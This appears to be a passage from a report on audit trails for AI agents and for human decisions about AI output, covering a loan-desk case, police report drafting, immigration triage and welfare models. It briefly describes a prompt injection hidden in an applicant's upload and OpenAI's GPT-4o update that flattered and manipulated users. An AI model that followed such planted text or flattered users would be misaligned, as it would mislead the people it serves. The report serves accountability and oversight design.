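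**Identity and authority.** Each agent should have its own identity, because when agents share an account, a reviewer can see only that one of them acted. This is a large administrative job. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the ratio of machine to human identities in companies at more than 80 to 1. They argue that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm.

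Knowing which agent acted does not establish that the action was permitted. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority through five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. They want every action to be traceable to a human whose authority it used. Otherwise the system is open to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a loan desk employee who is not allowed to open tax returns asks an agent that has access to them to summarise one. If the log names only the agent, the read will look permitted.

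At the loan desk, the agent usually starts work when an application arrives, without a request from any employee. In those cases, the entry should name the standing permission and the manager who approved it.

**Model and configuration.** An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model version. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose that the operating environment record the agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and settings when a task begins. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but do not test it. The proposal is still sensible. If someone at the lender shortened an instruction from "find the latest payslip" to "find a payslip", the agent might start choosing older documents even though the model had not changed.

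**Inputs.** The record should preserve or identify the text the model received, including the contents of documents, because a document can contain instructions that an agent may follow. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of a task, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from. If an applicant's upload contained hidden text telling the agent to ignore other documents, a log of permissions would look normal, and only the record of inputs would show why the agent stopped searching.

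*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to also keep reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. These traces can give an investigator useful leads, but the model writes them, so the record should label them as the agent's own statements.

A request and its outcome need separate entries in the record. In *Agenra*, a call that the monitor has approved may still fail, and sometimes nobody knows whether it took effect. The system still counts the attempt against the agent's quota and does not roll anything back. Wherever possible, the recorded outcome should come from the resource the call acted on. Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier could refer to a wrapper around the program instead of the program itself, so a task could be reported as stopped while the program kept running.

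Each entry by a sub-agent needs the identifier of the task that started that sub-agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka call every hand-over between agents a potential accountability gap. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so permissions will not show which agent acted. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge, so the identifier field may have to hold more than one parent.

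The Singapore Consensus gives the job of keeping the trail coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work among agents. If the lender's own agent passes payslips to a vendor's fraud-checking agent, the lender probably has that job. Its contract should require the vendor to carry the application number through every step and return it with the result.

### Writing the entry before the action

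The timing of a log entry matters as much as its fields. In a write-before-act design, the gateway logs what the agent is about to do, waits for confirmation that the entry is stored, and only then passes the request to the tool. It adds the result afterwards. If the machine crashes halfway, the log contains an attempt with no outcome, and someone knows to investigate. If the gateway acted first and logged afterwards, the same crash could leave no record of the action.

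Monitoring that runs alongside the agent does not provide this protection. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitoring is asynchronous, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping the agent then does not undo what it has done.

Waiting for the log adds a short delay to every call, which would hardly matter at the loan desk's rate of two or three records a minute. It is harder to decide what to do when the log is unavailable.

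When the logger fails, the lender could stop the agent, which engineers call failing closed. Nothing then happens off the record, but a day's outage would delay roughly 500 applications, the number the desk handles each working day. Anyone able to break the logger could also halt lending. If the lender lets the agent carry on, which engineers call failing open, applicants get their answers, but nobody can later establish what the agent did for them, and anyone who wants to act unseen can start by disabling the log.

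The right choice depends on the organisation. A hospital might reasonably let an agent continue during an outage, with staff taking notes by hand, if stopping it would delay urgent treatment. For the loan desk, a mixed rule works better because fetching a document is harmless until someone relies on it. The gateway can keep entries in a temporary queue that the agent can't access while the agent continues to gather documents. The loan software blocks any decision or payment until the entries for that application have reached the main log. The agent stops if the queue fills.

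The lender should record when each logging outage began and ended, so that later readers don't mistake a gap in the log for a period when the AI system did nothing. It should also switch the logger off from time to time to test whether the desk responds as planned. The tests for *Governed MCP* include this kind of check that the system fails closed.

### The missing entry for the income document

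With these arrangements, the refused applicant's file would have contained an entry like the one below. The gateway would have written everything in it except the result before the agent acted on the document.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:11, from the gateway's clock |
| Application | 4471 |
| Agent | Document agent, version 3.1 |
| Authority | Standing permission to read applicants' documents, approved by the head of loan operations |
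| Model and configuration | Model version, instruction set 12, list of permitted tools |
| Inputs | Application form, checklist of required documents |
| Tool call | Fetch an income document for application 4471 |
| Parent task | Intake of application 4471 |
| Result | Success at 10:02:12: payslip, issued 14 months before the application, with its hash from the document store |

With entries like this, the lender could search the month's other applications for income documents more than, say, three months old, and reopen those where the figure might have affected the decision. Recording which other documents were available in the store would help the lender tell whether the agent picked the wrong payslip or the applicant never supplied a newer one, since those problems need different fixes.

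The entry would not have prevented the refusal. The agent would still have put the old figure in the file, and the officer would still have seen it unless someone happened to read the log first.

### Requiring outside evidence before an action

One proposal would make the agent prove certain facts before it can act. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions treat doctors and other professionals. They do not monitor a doctor's thoughts, but they do require a valid licence and a check for drug interactions before a controlled prescription goes through. Salfeld-Nebgen applies the same approach to agents:

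1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central hub issues a unique identifier for that request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each of several independent services. Each service checks one fact and includes the identifier and an expiry time in its statement.
3. The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses the action unless the rule permits it.
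4. If the request passes, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It also records the decision and the evidence.

The agent does not hold the services' signing keys, so it cannot forge a statement. It also cannot reuse an old one, because the identifier would not match. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, before an agent can release new software, it needs separate evidence that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the change and left no comments unresolved, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

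The lender could treat entering an income figure as an action of this kind. The document store would sign a statement giving the payslip's date, and the hub would reject the entry if the payslip was more than three months old, so the figure would never have reached the model. For a check this simple, the lender could get much the same protection from a date rule in its gateway. Salfeld-Nebgen's method is more useful when another organisation holds the necessary fact, for example when an employer has to confirm the applicant's salary.

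A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If the document store reported the date of the upload instead of the date on the payslip, an old payslip uploaded yesterday would pass the check. Facts can also change between the check and the action, and an expiry time only shortens that interval. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges both limits, and also that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules.

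Someone has to decide which actions need evidence and what the rule should be. If the lender had left document fetching off the list, the old payslip would still have gone through. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples but does not measure how many errors the method would prevent or how much delay it would add. He concedes that the overhead may be too high for routine operations. Checking salaries with employers for all 10,000 applications would be hard to justify, so the lender might start with borderline cases, where a wrong income figure is most likely to change the outcome.

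## Recording what people did with the AI's output

The gateway's entry for application 4471 would show that the agent fetched an old payslip, but not why the officer refused the loan. The officer may have opened the payslip and distrusted it, or may never have looked at it. To know which happened, the lender needs to record the officer's work as specifically as it records the agent's.

### Five responses to a recommendation

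A person can accept an AI system's output, edit it, override it, escalate the case or do nothing. A yes-or-no field for overrides records most of these as "no", although a reviewer would ask different questions about each.

| Response | Example at the loan desk | What to record about it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: adopting the output unchanged | Officer approves a loan that the model recommended | Main reason for agreeing, officer's approval limit |
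| Edit: changing part of the output and keeping the rest | Officer corrects the income figure that the agent entered | Old and new values, evidence for the new one, permission to change data |
| Override: reversing the output or setting it aside | Officer refuses a loan that the model recommended | Recommendation, decision, reason, any second approval that policy requires |
| Escalation: passing the case to someone else | Officer sends the case to a senior underwriter | The question the officer could not settle, who received it, what they decided |
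| Inaction: leaving the output without a response | Case waits in a queue until the applicant withdraws | When it reached the officer, whether anyone opened it, which rule closed it |

An edit is a partial override, but it should have its own row because it can be recorded as an acceptance. If the officer changes the income figure and then approves the loan as the model recommended, comparing the recommendation with the final decision won't reveal the edit.

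People rarely report their own inaction, so software has to record it. This matters most where a default applies if nobody responds. Suppose the lender let recommendations take effect after two days without a response. The loan ledger would show an approval under the officer's name that looked the same as one the officer had actually made.

All five responses need a record of what the person saw. Storing the model's output is not enough, because the screen may have left part of it out. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale. If the lender's screen displayed an income figure without the payslip's date, whoever designed the screen shares the blame if an officer missed the date.

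It is easy to record how long an officer has a file open, but also easy to misinterpret it. A file open for twenty minutes may have been left open while the officer was at lunch. Timings also let managers monitor their staff, so the lender should restrict who can see them.

Earnest's written policy allowed only a senior officer or a committee to approve exceptions, so a record with just the underwriter's name could not show whether either had approved one. The lender should also record the decision-maker's role and approval limit on the day of the decision, and the name of any second approver.

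### Why acceptances need records

Accepting an AI's output is a decision, just as overriding it is, and it may be a worse one. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever the organisation calls it. Yet most organisations would start by recording overrides, because overrides seem unusual.

It gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. A list of their final decisions could not show how often they agreed with a score after thinking about the case and how often they just deferred to it.

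The EDPS also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and new readers. An organisation that documents only overrides will miss such errors, because the person agreed with the AI system.

Some of these errors are easy to miss. *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, recounts a healthcare worker's testimony about an HIV-positive patient who mentioned pine needles in their yard. The AI system's notes described the patient as an intravenous drug user. A hurried doctor could sign such a note, which would leave a signed false statement in the record.

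The lender also has a practical reason to record why an officer agreed with a recommendation to refuse. The letter to the applicant has to give reasons, and if the officer clicked "agree" and wrote nothing, whoever drafts the letter has to guess them.

An acceptance record still cannot prove that the officer thought about the case. To get some evidence, the lender could take a random sample of applications and hide the recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional view. If officers often change their views to match the recommendation and rarely give a reason that refers to the file, that suggests they are deferring to the model.

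### Police reports that lost their first drafts

With Draft One, from the Taser and body-camera company Axon, an AI system and a police officer write a report together, and nobody keeps the AI's part. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera and drafts a report from the transcript. The officer checks the draft, fills gaps the software marked, and puts the text into the official report.

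The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of the product in July 2025, based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither the draft nor any edited version. The officer copied the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If the report contained a biased or false sentence, no record showed whether the officer or the AI had written it. If the officer had generated several drafts, nobody could check whether the AI had interpreted the same audio differently each time. Axon promoted its audit log as the main transparency measure, but EFF found that the examples it obtained revealed little about how officers used the tool.

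A court that doubts a sentence in a hand-typed police report can question its one author about it, but an officer who used Draft One can truthfully reply that they do not remember whether the sentence was theirs. A defender of Draft One's design could answer that police departments have always kept the final report, and that officers who typed their reports by hand left no drafts either. On this view, how the words got there should not matter, because the officer signs the report and answers for it. This is a fair point about who is responsible, but the court may still not learn who wrote the sentence.

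EFF adds that the missing draft gives a dishonest officer an excuse. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report can blame the AI and admit only to careless editing, which is much less serious than lying in court. If the draft were saved, a defence lawyer could test that excuse by checking whether the draft contained the disputed statement. The prosecutor of King County, Washington, has forbidden local officers from using Draft One, fearing that it is unreliable.

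### What California requires and what Draft One now keeps

California's governor signed SB 524, which sets transparency requirements for police use of generative AI in writing reports, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Public defenders sponsored the law. Kate Chatfield, the director of their association, argued in a California Senate press release that "too often, police narratives become the default truth." Putman reports in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* that police groups objected to the administrative burden, although the Fresno police said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails.

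Axon told reporters that it was committed to complying with the law. It has since added a way to keep original drafts, which its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes. The table compares that feature with the requirements of SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

| Item | California law | Draft One with draft retention switched on |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Agency must keep it as long as the official report | Kept, in its unedited form |
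| Officer's edits along the way | No duty to keep them | Not kept |
| Notes the officer gave the AI | No duty to keep them | Not kept; the audit trail shows only whether the officer gave any |
| Who used the AI, and which footage | Agency must keep both as long as the report | In the audit trail |
| Officer's review | Signature verifying that the facts are true | Typed name under a statement that the agency can reword |

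A reader can compare the first draft with the final report to see what changed, which is a large improvement on the old design. The reader still cannot see why the officer made a change or how long the review took, because the law requires the audit trail to cover only the user and the footage.

The officer's notes cause a subtler problem. Before generating a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details, which Draft One works into the narrative. If the agency allows it, an officer can even produce a draft from notes alone, with no footage. California defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but a false claim from the officer's notes would appear in the saved draft in the AI's prose. A lawyer comparing the two versions would conclude that the AI had invented it. The officer could then blame the AI, and the saved draft would support that excuse instead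 of testing it. Keeping the notes would solve this, and the lender should likewise keep anything an officer types into its own AI tools.

The original California bill would have required agencies to keep every draft created before the final report. The enacted law requires them to keep only the first draft. This saves storage and spares officers some embarrassment over abandoned drafts, but if an officer rejects that draft and generates another, the agency can comply without keeping the draft the officer used. The July 2025 version of the bill also placed the duty to maintain the audit trail on the program that generates the report, but the final law places it on the police agency.

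An agency has to get the settings right to keep its drafts. Draft retention is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A second setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. The guide advises agencies that keep reports longer than footage to leave this setting off, because it would delete their drafts too early. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case also deletes the original drafts in full, unless someone downloads them first.

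Draft One has several features meant to make officers read what they sign, and some of them are better than others as evidence:

- Agencies can make officers change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the target without checking a single fact, and an officer with an accurate draft has to alter it anyway.
- Agencies can have the software insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting. This shows that the officer skimmed the text. It does not show that they compared it with what happened.
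- Officers must type their name under an acknowledgement before copying the draft. But they can copy it in pieces of 250 characters, up to half its length, before the software asks for a signature.
- The audit trail records the type of incident and the charge level with each request. By default, Draft One refuses to draft reports on felonies or arrests, so if an officer is turned down and then changes the incident details to get a draft, the trail shows both requests.

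The last of these is the most useful to an auditor because it records what the officer did to get around a control without relying on the officer to report it.

### Requiring reasons only for disagreement

Many forms require people to give a reason only when they depart from the AI's output. The Decision Event Schema has the same bias if an organisation stores each case as a model decision.

Such a rule would matter for systems such as the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC). IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which case a staff member should consider next and for what action. The staff member accepts or rejects the recommendation. In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International complained to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about IPIC and a related tool in its *Complaint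 against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) describes how the Home Office had already defended the tool in a freedom of information dispute. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in a separate casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules each year. The ICO accepted this account and let the Home Office withhold parts of the user guides.

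These assurances rule out pressure from targets, but paperwork could still discourage caseworkers from rejecting recommendations. If rejecting a recommendation took a paragraph and accepting it took a click, a caseworker with a long queue would have a reason to accept, even if every manager sincerely encouraged rejections. The split between two systems also means that, unless the acceptance and the later action share an identifier, a reviewer cannot tell whether the recommendation led to the action or the caseworker would have taken it anyway.

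Organisations have a reasonable case for asking staff to explain overriding the AI but not agreeing with it. The organisation has presumably tested its model, so departing from it needs a justification that agreeing does not. Unexplained overrides also let staff treat similar people differently. The refused applicant, for example, may have met a strict officer on a bad day. If an organisation stopped requiring reasons in order to encourage overrides, arbitrary ones would be harder to find.

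A one-sided form, however, changes behaviour as well as recording it. Each override takes the officer time and creates a signed statement that somebody may later use against them. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct. If the form discourages the overrides officers are least sure about, it will discourage some good ones, and managers may take the falling override rate as proof that the model is working.

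The argument about arbitrariness supports requiring reasons for overrides, but it doesn't support exempting acceptances. Asking for the same short entry in both cases keeps the reasons on record and removes the incentive to agree with the AI just to avoid writing one. The extra work is manageable if the form is short. For the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, ten seconds each would add about 28 hours of work a month, and a full minute each would add about 167.

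The lender can also measure the form's effect by introducing it first for randomly chosen officers and comparing their override rates with those of the others. If the officers using the form overrode less often, someone would still need to review a sample of the cases to tell whether the form had prevented careless overrides or justified ones.

### How blame discourages a written record

Equal paperwork does not remove the fear of being blamed, and experiments with mock jurors suggest the fear has some basis. A team led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, asked more than 1,300 laypeople to judge invented malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

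The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI. The other four varied whether an AI system had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient's side |
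|---|---|
| Nothing; no AI in the case | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed the bleed considerably more harshly if an AI system had caught it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and the effect of the error rates fits that explanation.

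A professional who knows this has a motive to leave no trace of disagreement. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep a permanent record of AI findings on the stored images, which makes disagreement hard to hide. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit affected more than 52% of respondents.

The experiment does not measure whether radiologists avoid records. It also covers only disagreements in which the AI was right and the patient came to harm. Patients have little reason to sue when the radiologist was right, so a jury would seldom see cases where the record makes the radiologist look good. Participants also read short descriptions on their own, without the expert witnesses and group deliberation of a real trial.

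A second experiment, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), separates disagreeing with AI from departing from normal care. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in the final analysis rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

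When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The American averages were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting the advice scored about the same, although scores could differ by up to half a standard deviation and still count as the same.

A doctor who rejected standard advice also gave an unusual dose, so that first comparison mixes two possible faults. Sorting the American ratings by the dose the patient received makes the effect of the AI clearer:

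| Dose the patient received | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, a doctor who disagreed with the AI was rated about 0.4 points lower. The penalty was modest, and even the lowest rating was above the middle of the scale. The German results were less consistent. Among laypeople the penalty was clear only for standard doses, and among doctors only for nonstandard ones.

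These results give the lender a reason to store more about the AI alongside each override. If the record includes the model's error rate on similar applications, a later reader is less likely to assume that the officer should have followed the model. If it names the policy the officer applied, the reader can see that the officer was following normal practice. The way people work with the AI may also matter. Bernstein's team ran a follow-up with 282 participants to test whether the radiologist's own behaviour affects blame. Its title, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, indicates their conclusion that a change in working practice can help.

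If managers bring up an officer's overrides only when one goes wrong, officers will learn to agree with the model. Reviewing a sample of acceptances at the same meetings would at least subject acceptances and overrides to the same scrutiny.

### Reason codes and free text

A reason code is an entry from a fixed list, such as "income too low for the amount". An officer can choose a code in a few seconds, and the lender can count how often each one is used. If one officer uses "unstable employment" five times as often as everyone else, a manager can see it in a spreadsheet.

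Reason codes fail when the list omits the real reason, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest's drop-down menu. A code can also be too broad to be useful. For example, "Does not meet policy" fits almost any refusal, so busy staff will soon choose it by default.

Free text lets the officer describe what was unusual about the case, which is often why they overrode the model. It takes longer to write and much longer to review. Officers may paste the same sentence into every file, or have an AI assistant write a fluent reason that wasn't their actual reason. They may also include private details about the applicant that the lender doesn't need.

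Using both a code and text is better than using only one, provided that the text records something different from the code. The code gives the type of reason, and the text, limited to a sentence, identifies the fact in the file that supports it. For example, if the code is "Income too low" and the text is "monthly repayment is over half the income on the payslip", a reviewer can check the reason against the payslip. A sentence that would fit any applicant is easy to notice because it refers to nothing in the file.

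The list needs an "other" option that requires a written explanation, and someone has to read those entries every month. If the same explanation keeps appearing, it should become a code. If nobody uses "other", the lender should ask officers why, since no list of reasons is likely to be complete.

### A short form for the loan officer

The form below fits on one screen. The sample entries show what it might have contained for the refused applicant. The software fills in the first three rows, so the officer makes at most five entries.

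| Field | Entry for application 4471 | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | "Approve", the model's confidence and error rate, an income figure with no payslip date | A reviewer can judge the officer only on what the officer could see |
| Documents opened, and time from opening to decision | Application form; payslip not opened; 2 minutes | Software does not misremember, and staff cannot tick a box to improve it |
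| Officer's role and approval limit | Loan officer, within limit | Shows whether the officer was allowed to decide |
| Decision | Refuse | The buttons for approving, refusing and escalating are the same size, and none is selected in advance |
| Main reason | Income too low for the amount | A code lets the lender compare officers and similar applicants |
| Fact that supports it | "Repayment is over half of monthly income." | Gives a reviewer something to check, and gives the refusal letter a specific reason |
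| Policy applied | Credit committee instruction on borderline cases, with its version | Links the refusal to the committee's decision |
| Second approver, if policy requires one | Not required | Shows who allowed an exception |

Policy has its own row because officers would otherwise give it as the reason, and "the committee told us to be strict" contains no information about this applicant. The separate row also lets the lender find every refusal that followed the instruction if the committee later withdraws it.

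Officers use the same form when they agree with the model. The form has no box marked "I have reviewed the file", because the list of opened documents is better evidence and a box would only add a click. When officers escalate, they use the reason field to state the question they could not answer, and the senior underwriter completes their own form.

With these entries, a reviewer handling the applicant's complaint would notice that the officer relied on an income figure without opening the payslip behind it. The reviewer would then have a reason to open the payslip and check its date.

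Officers will sometimes realise later that they left something out of an entry. They should be able to add it, but the software should date the addition and keep the original entry. Otherwise a reader could mistake a reason written after a complaint for one written before the refusal.

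## Linking institutional decisions to technical evidence

The officer's form has a row for the credit committee's instruction and its version. That row is useful only if it points to a record of what the committee decided and why. At the loan desk, the row points to signed minutes that cite no test result.

### How approvals lose their evidence

An institution can have good technical evidence and still be unable to connect it to what it approved. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which version was live, who approved it and whether anyone made an emergency change. They write that in many real deployments this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

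Email is probably the most common way to lose the link between a decision and its evidence. If a manager approves a new threshold by replying "fine by me", the approval sits in one inbox and the test result in an analyst's folder. Minutes last longer, but they rarely identify exactly what the committee approved.

A subtler problem is that test results may not apply to the model version in use. Suppose the lender tests version 6 of its model in March, the committee approves "the model" in April, and engineers switch to version 7 in May. The minutes are accurate, but nobody has tested the model that is now scoring applicants. Even if the version stays the same, the results may not apply if the lender tested the model on existing customers and then uses it for first-time borrowers.

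Summaries can also leave out caveats. An analyst might report that defaults on borderline loans rose, but that the sample was small and mostly from one region. If a manager's slide mentions only the rise, the committee approves a stricter policy thinking the evidence is stronger than it is. Nobody has lied, and anyone who checked the slide against the study would find the claim there.

### Approvals, waivers and attestations

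Ojewale and colleagues at Brown University propose recording human decisions and technical events in the same audit trail. The trail covers training data, model choice, testing, deployment, monitoring and incidents. It has three layers, which they call capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to the tools that staff already use. An emitter writes an entry when a training run starts, a test finishes or someone changes the settings of a live model. Software cannot detect a judgement, so people enter their own decisions as one of three types of event.

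| Event | What it records | Example at the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permission to use a dataset, deploy a model version or widen its use | Committee allows the model to score first-time borrowers |
| Risk waiver | A departure from a normal control, limited in time or scope | Head of lending lets a new version run for two weeks before its fairness test is complete |
| Attestation | A statement that something is true | Chief analyst states that the default study used the version now live |

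Each entry names the owner of the decision, the reason for it, the items it applies to and any constraints, such as permitted groups of users. It also cites supporting documents, such as a test report or risk assessment. Waivers are worth keeping separate from approvals because a waiver means that the lender has not met one of its own controls, and someone must review it when its time limit expires.

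The store layer keeps all of these events in one sequence, in which later changes can be detected. A supplier that will not share its logs can instead publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The lender could then confirm that its supplier had a test record for the model it bought, but could not judge whether the test was any good.

The use layer is for auditors, who can check that the stored trail is intact, rebuild the history of one model, compare two approved versions, and export the relevant entries for an investigation. The system can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

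All of this relies on shared identifiers. Every event has fields for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so a simple search can join a test result, an approval and a live system that refer to the same model. The lender would need more fields, because the core list has no identifier for a lending policy or an individual application, and the credit committee addressed its instruction to officers, not to a model. The framework lets each sector write a "profile" with extra required fields, so the lender's profile could include policy and application numbers.

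### Requiring an approval before deployment

A profile can also contain rules. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a high-risk profile that requires an approval "in scope" before any deployment is complete. Under this rule, an approval of version 6 for existing customers would not cover version 7, or version 6 for first-time borrowers.

An auditor could use this rule to find unapproved deployments, but by then the model may have scored thousands of applicants. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* therefore argues for requiring review before action. It distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which certain actions cannot happen until a person has judged them. Its prototype assigns each case one of four levels of review, and the two strictest suspend the case until someone looks at it.

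In a test on 11 appeals against refusals of medical cover, the prototype sent its wrong answers to a person before acting on them. Two simpler designs each acted on five or six wrong answers without warning. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how often this would work, but they illustrate why tests should measure more than accuracy.

The lender could apply the same principle to its own releases. Its deployment software would block a model from being switched on without an approval that matched the model version, the type of applicant and the date. Staff will sometimes need to bypass this check, for example to fix a fault on a Sunday night. A waiver with a named owner and an end date lets them do so, and is better than an engineer quietly disabling the check. If staff renew the same waiver every month, though, the check no longer controls releases as the lender believes it does.

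Ojewale and colleagues have built an open-source software library, a proof of concept that covers only part of their design. It records training, testing and live use, and has commands for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. They have not run a field trial, and they leave open whether an audit trail would change how people behave. They also accept that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. For example, an approval dated one day after a test report does not prove that the report influenced the decision.

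### How OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

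OpenAI had plenty of evidence before the launch:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version, users seemed to like it.
- Its safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.
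- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of testers' subjective concerns, even though the measurements were good. It launched the update because users had responded well, and now calls this "the wrong call".

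Putting the question that way required the testers to prove that something was wrong. It also suggested that the numbers contradicted the testers, although the numbers contained little information about sycophancy. The testers' evidence was vague, but it was the only evidence that bore on the problem.

The favourable numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model trained partly to earn good ratings would tend to do well on a test that measures them. An approval record that listed each test next to what the update had changed might have made this overlap obvious.

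The decision has a fair defence, since experienced testers probably find something slightly off in most new models, and a company that stopped for every vague concern would release very little. But OpenAI had options between launching and cancelling. It could have recorded the concern, asked the testers for the conversations that prompted it, and specified what result would settle it. Those steps might have led to a test for flattery.

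OpenAI responded by committing to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. Explicit approval is an improvement because somebody has to take a position on behaviour. However, the published account uses "we" throughout and does not identify the person or committee that made the decision. Those names have to be in the company's internal record, although it may have good reasons to leave them out of a blog post.

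*Who Can Say No?* proposes a decision record that would name them. An AI company's safety framework should also state who decides on a release, which results they must see, and what they must write down if they go against internal safety advice. Without that last requirement, the only record of an overruled warning may be in the inbox of the person who gave it.

### Why Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud model

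Amsterdam also had both favourable results and unresolved doubts, but it made the opposite decision. The city had built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation because they might contain errors. An investigation could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and could delay money that people needed.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city used its pilot to test whether the model could assess applicants without bias, and whether it could do so better than caseworkers. The city had also chosen a definition of bias, which turned out to matter a great deal. The figures in the table are for the first version of the model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

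| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who needed none | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

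The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These results are compatible because the second row is the first row multiplied by the last. If the model flags one group more often, it can wrongly flag an equal share of each group only if its flags on that group are more often correct.

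The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgment, which a record containing only "passed bias test" would have hidden.

The first version failed by the city's chosen measure. The team reweighted past cases in the training data by nationality and outcome, and most of the gap disappeared. The city ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that bias had returned in the other direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

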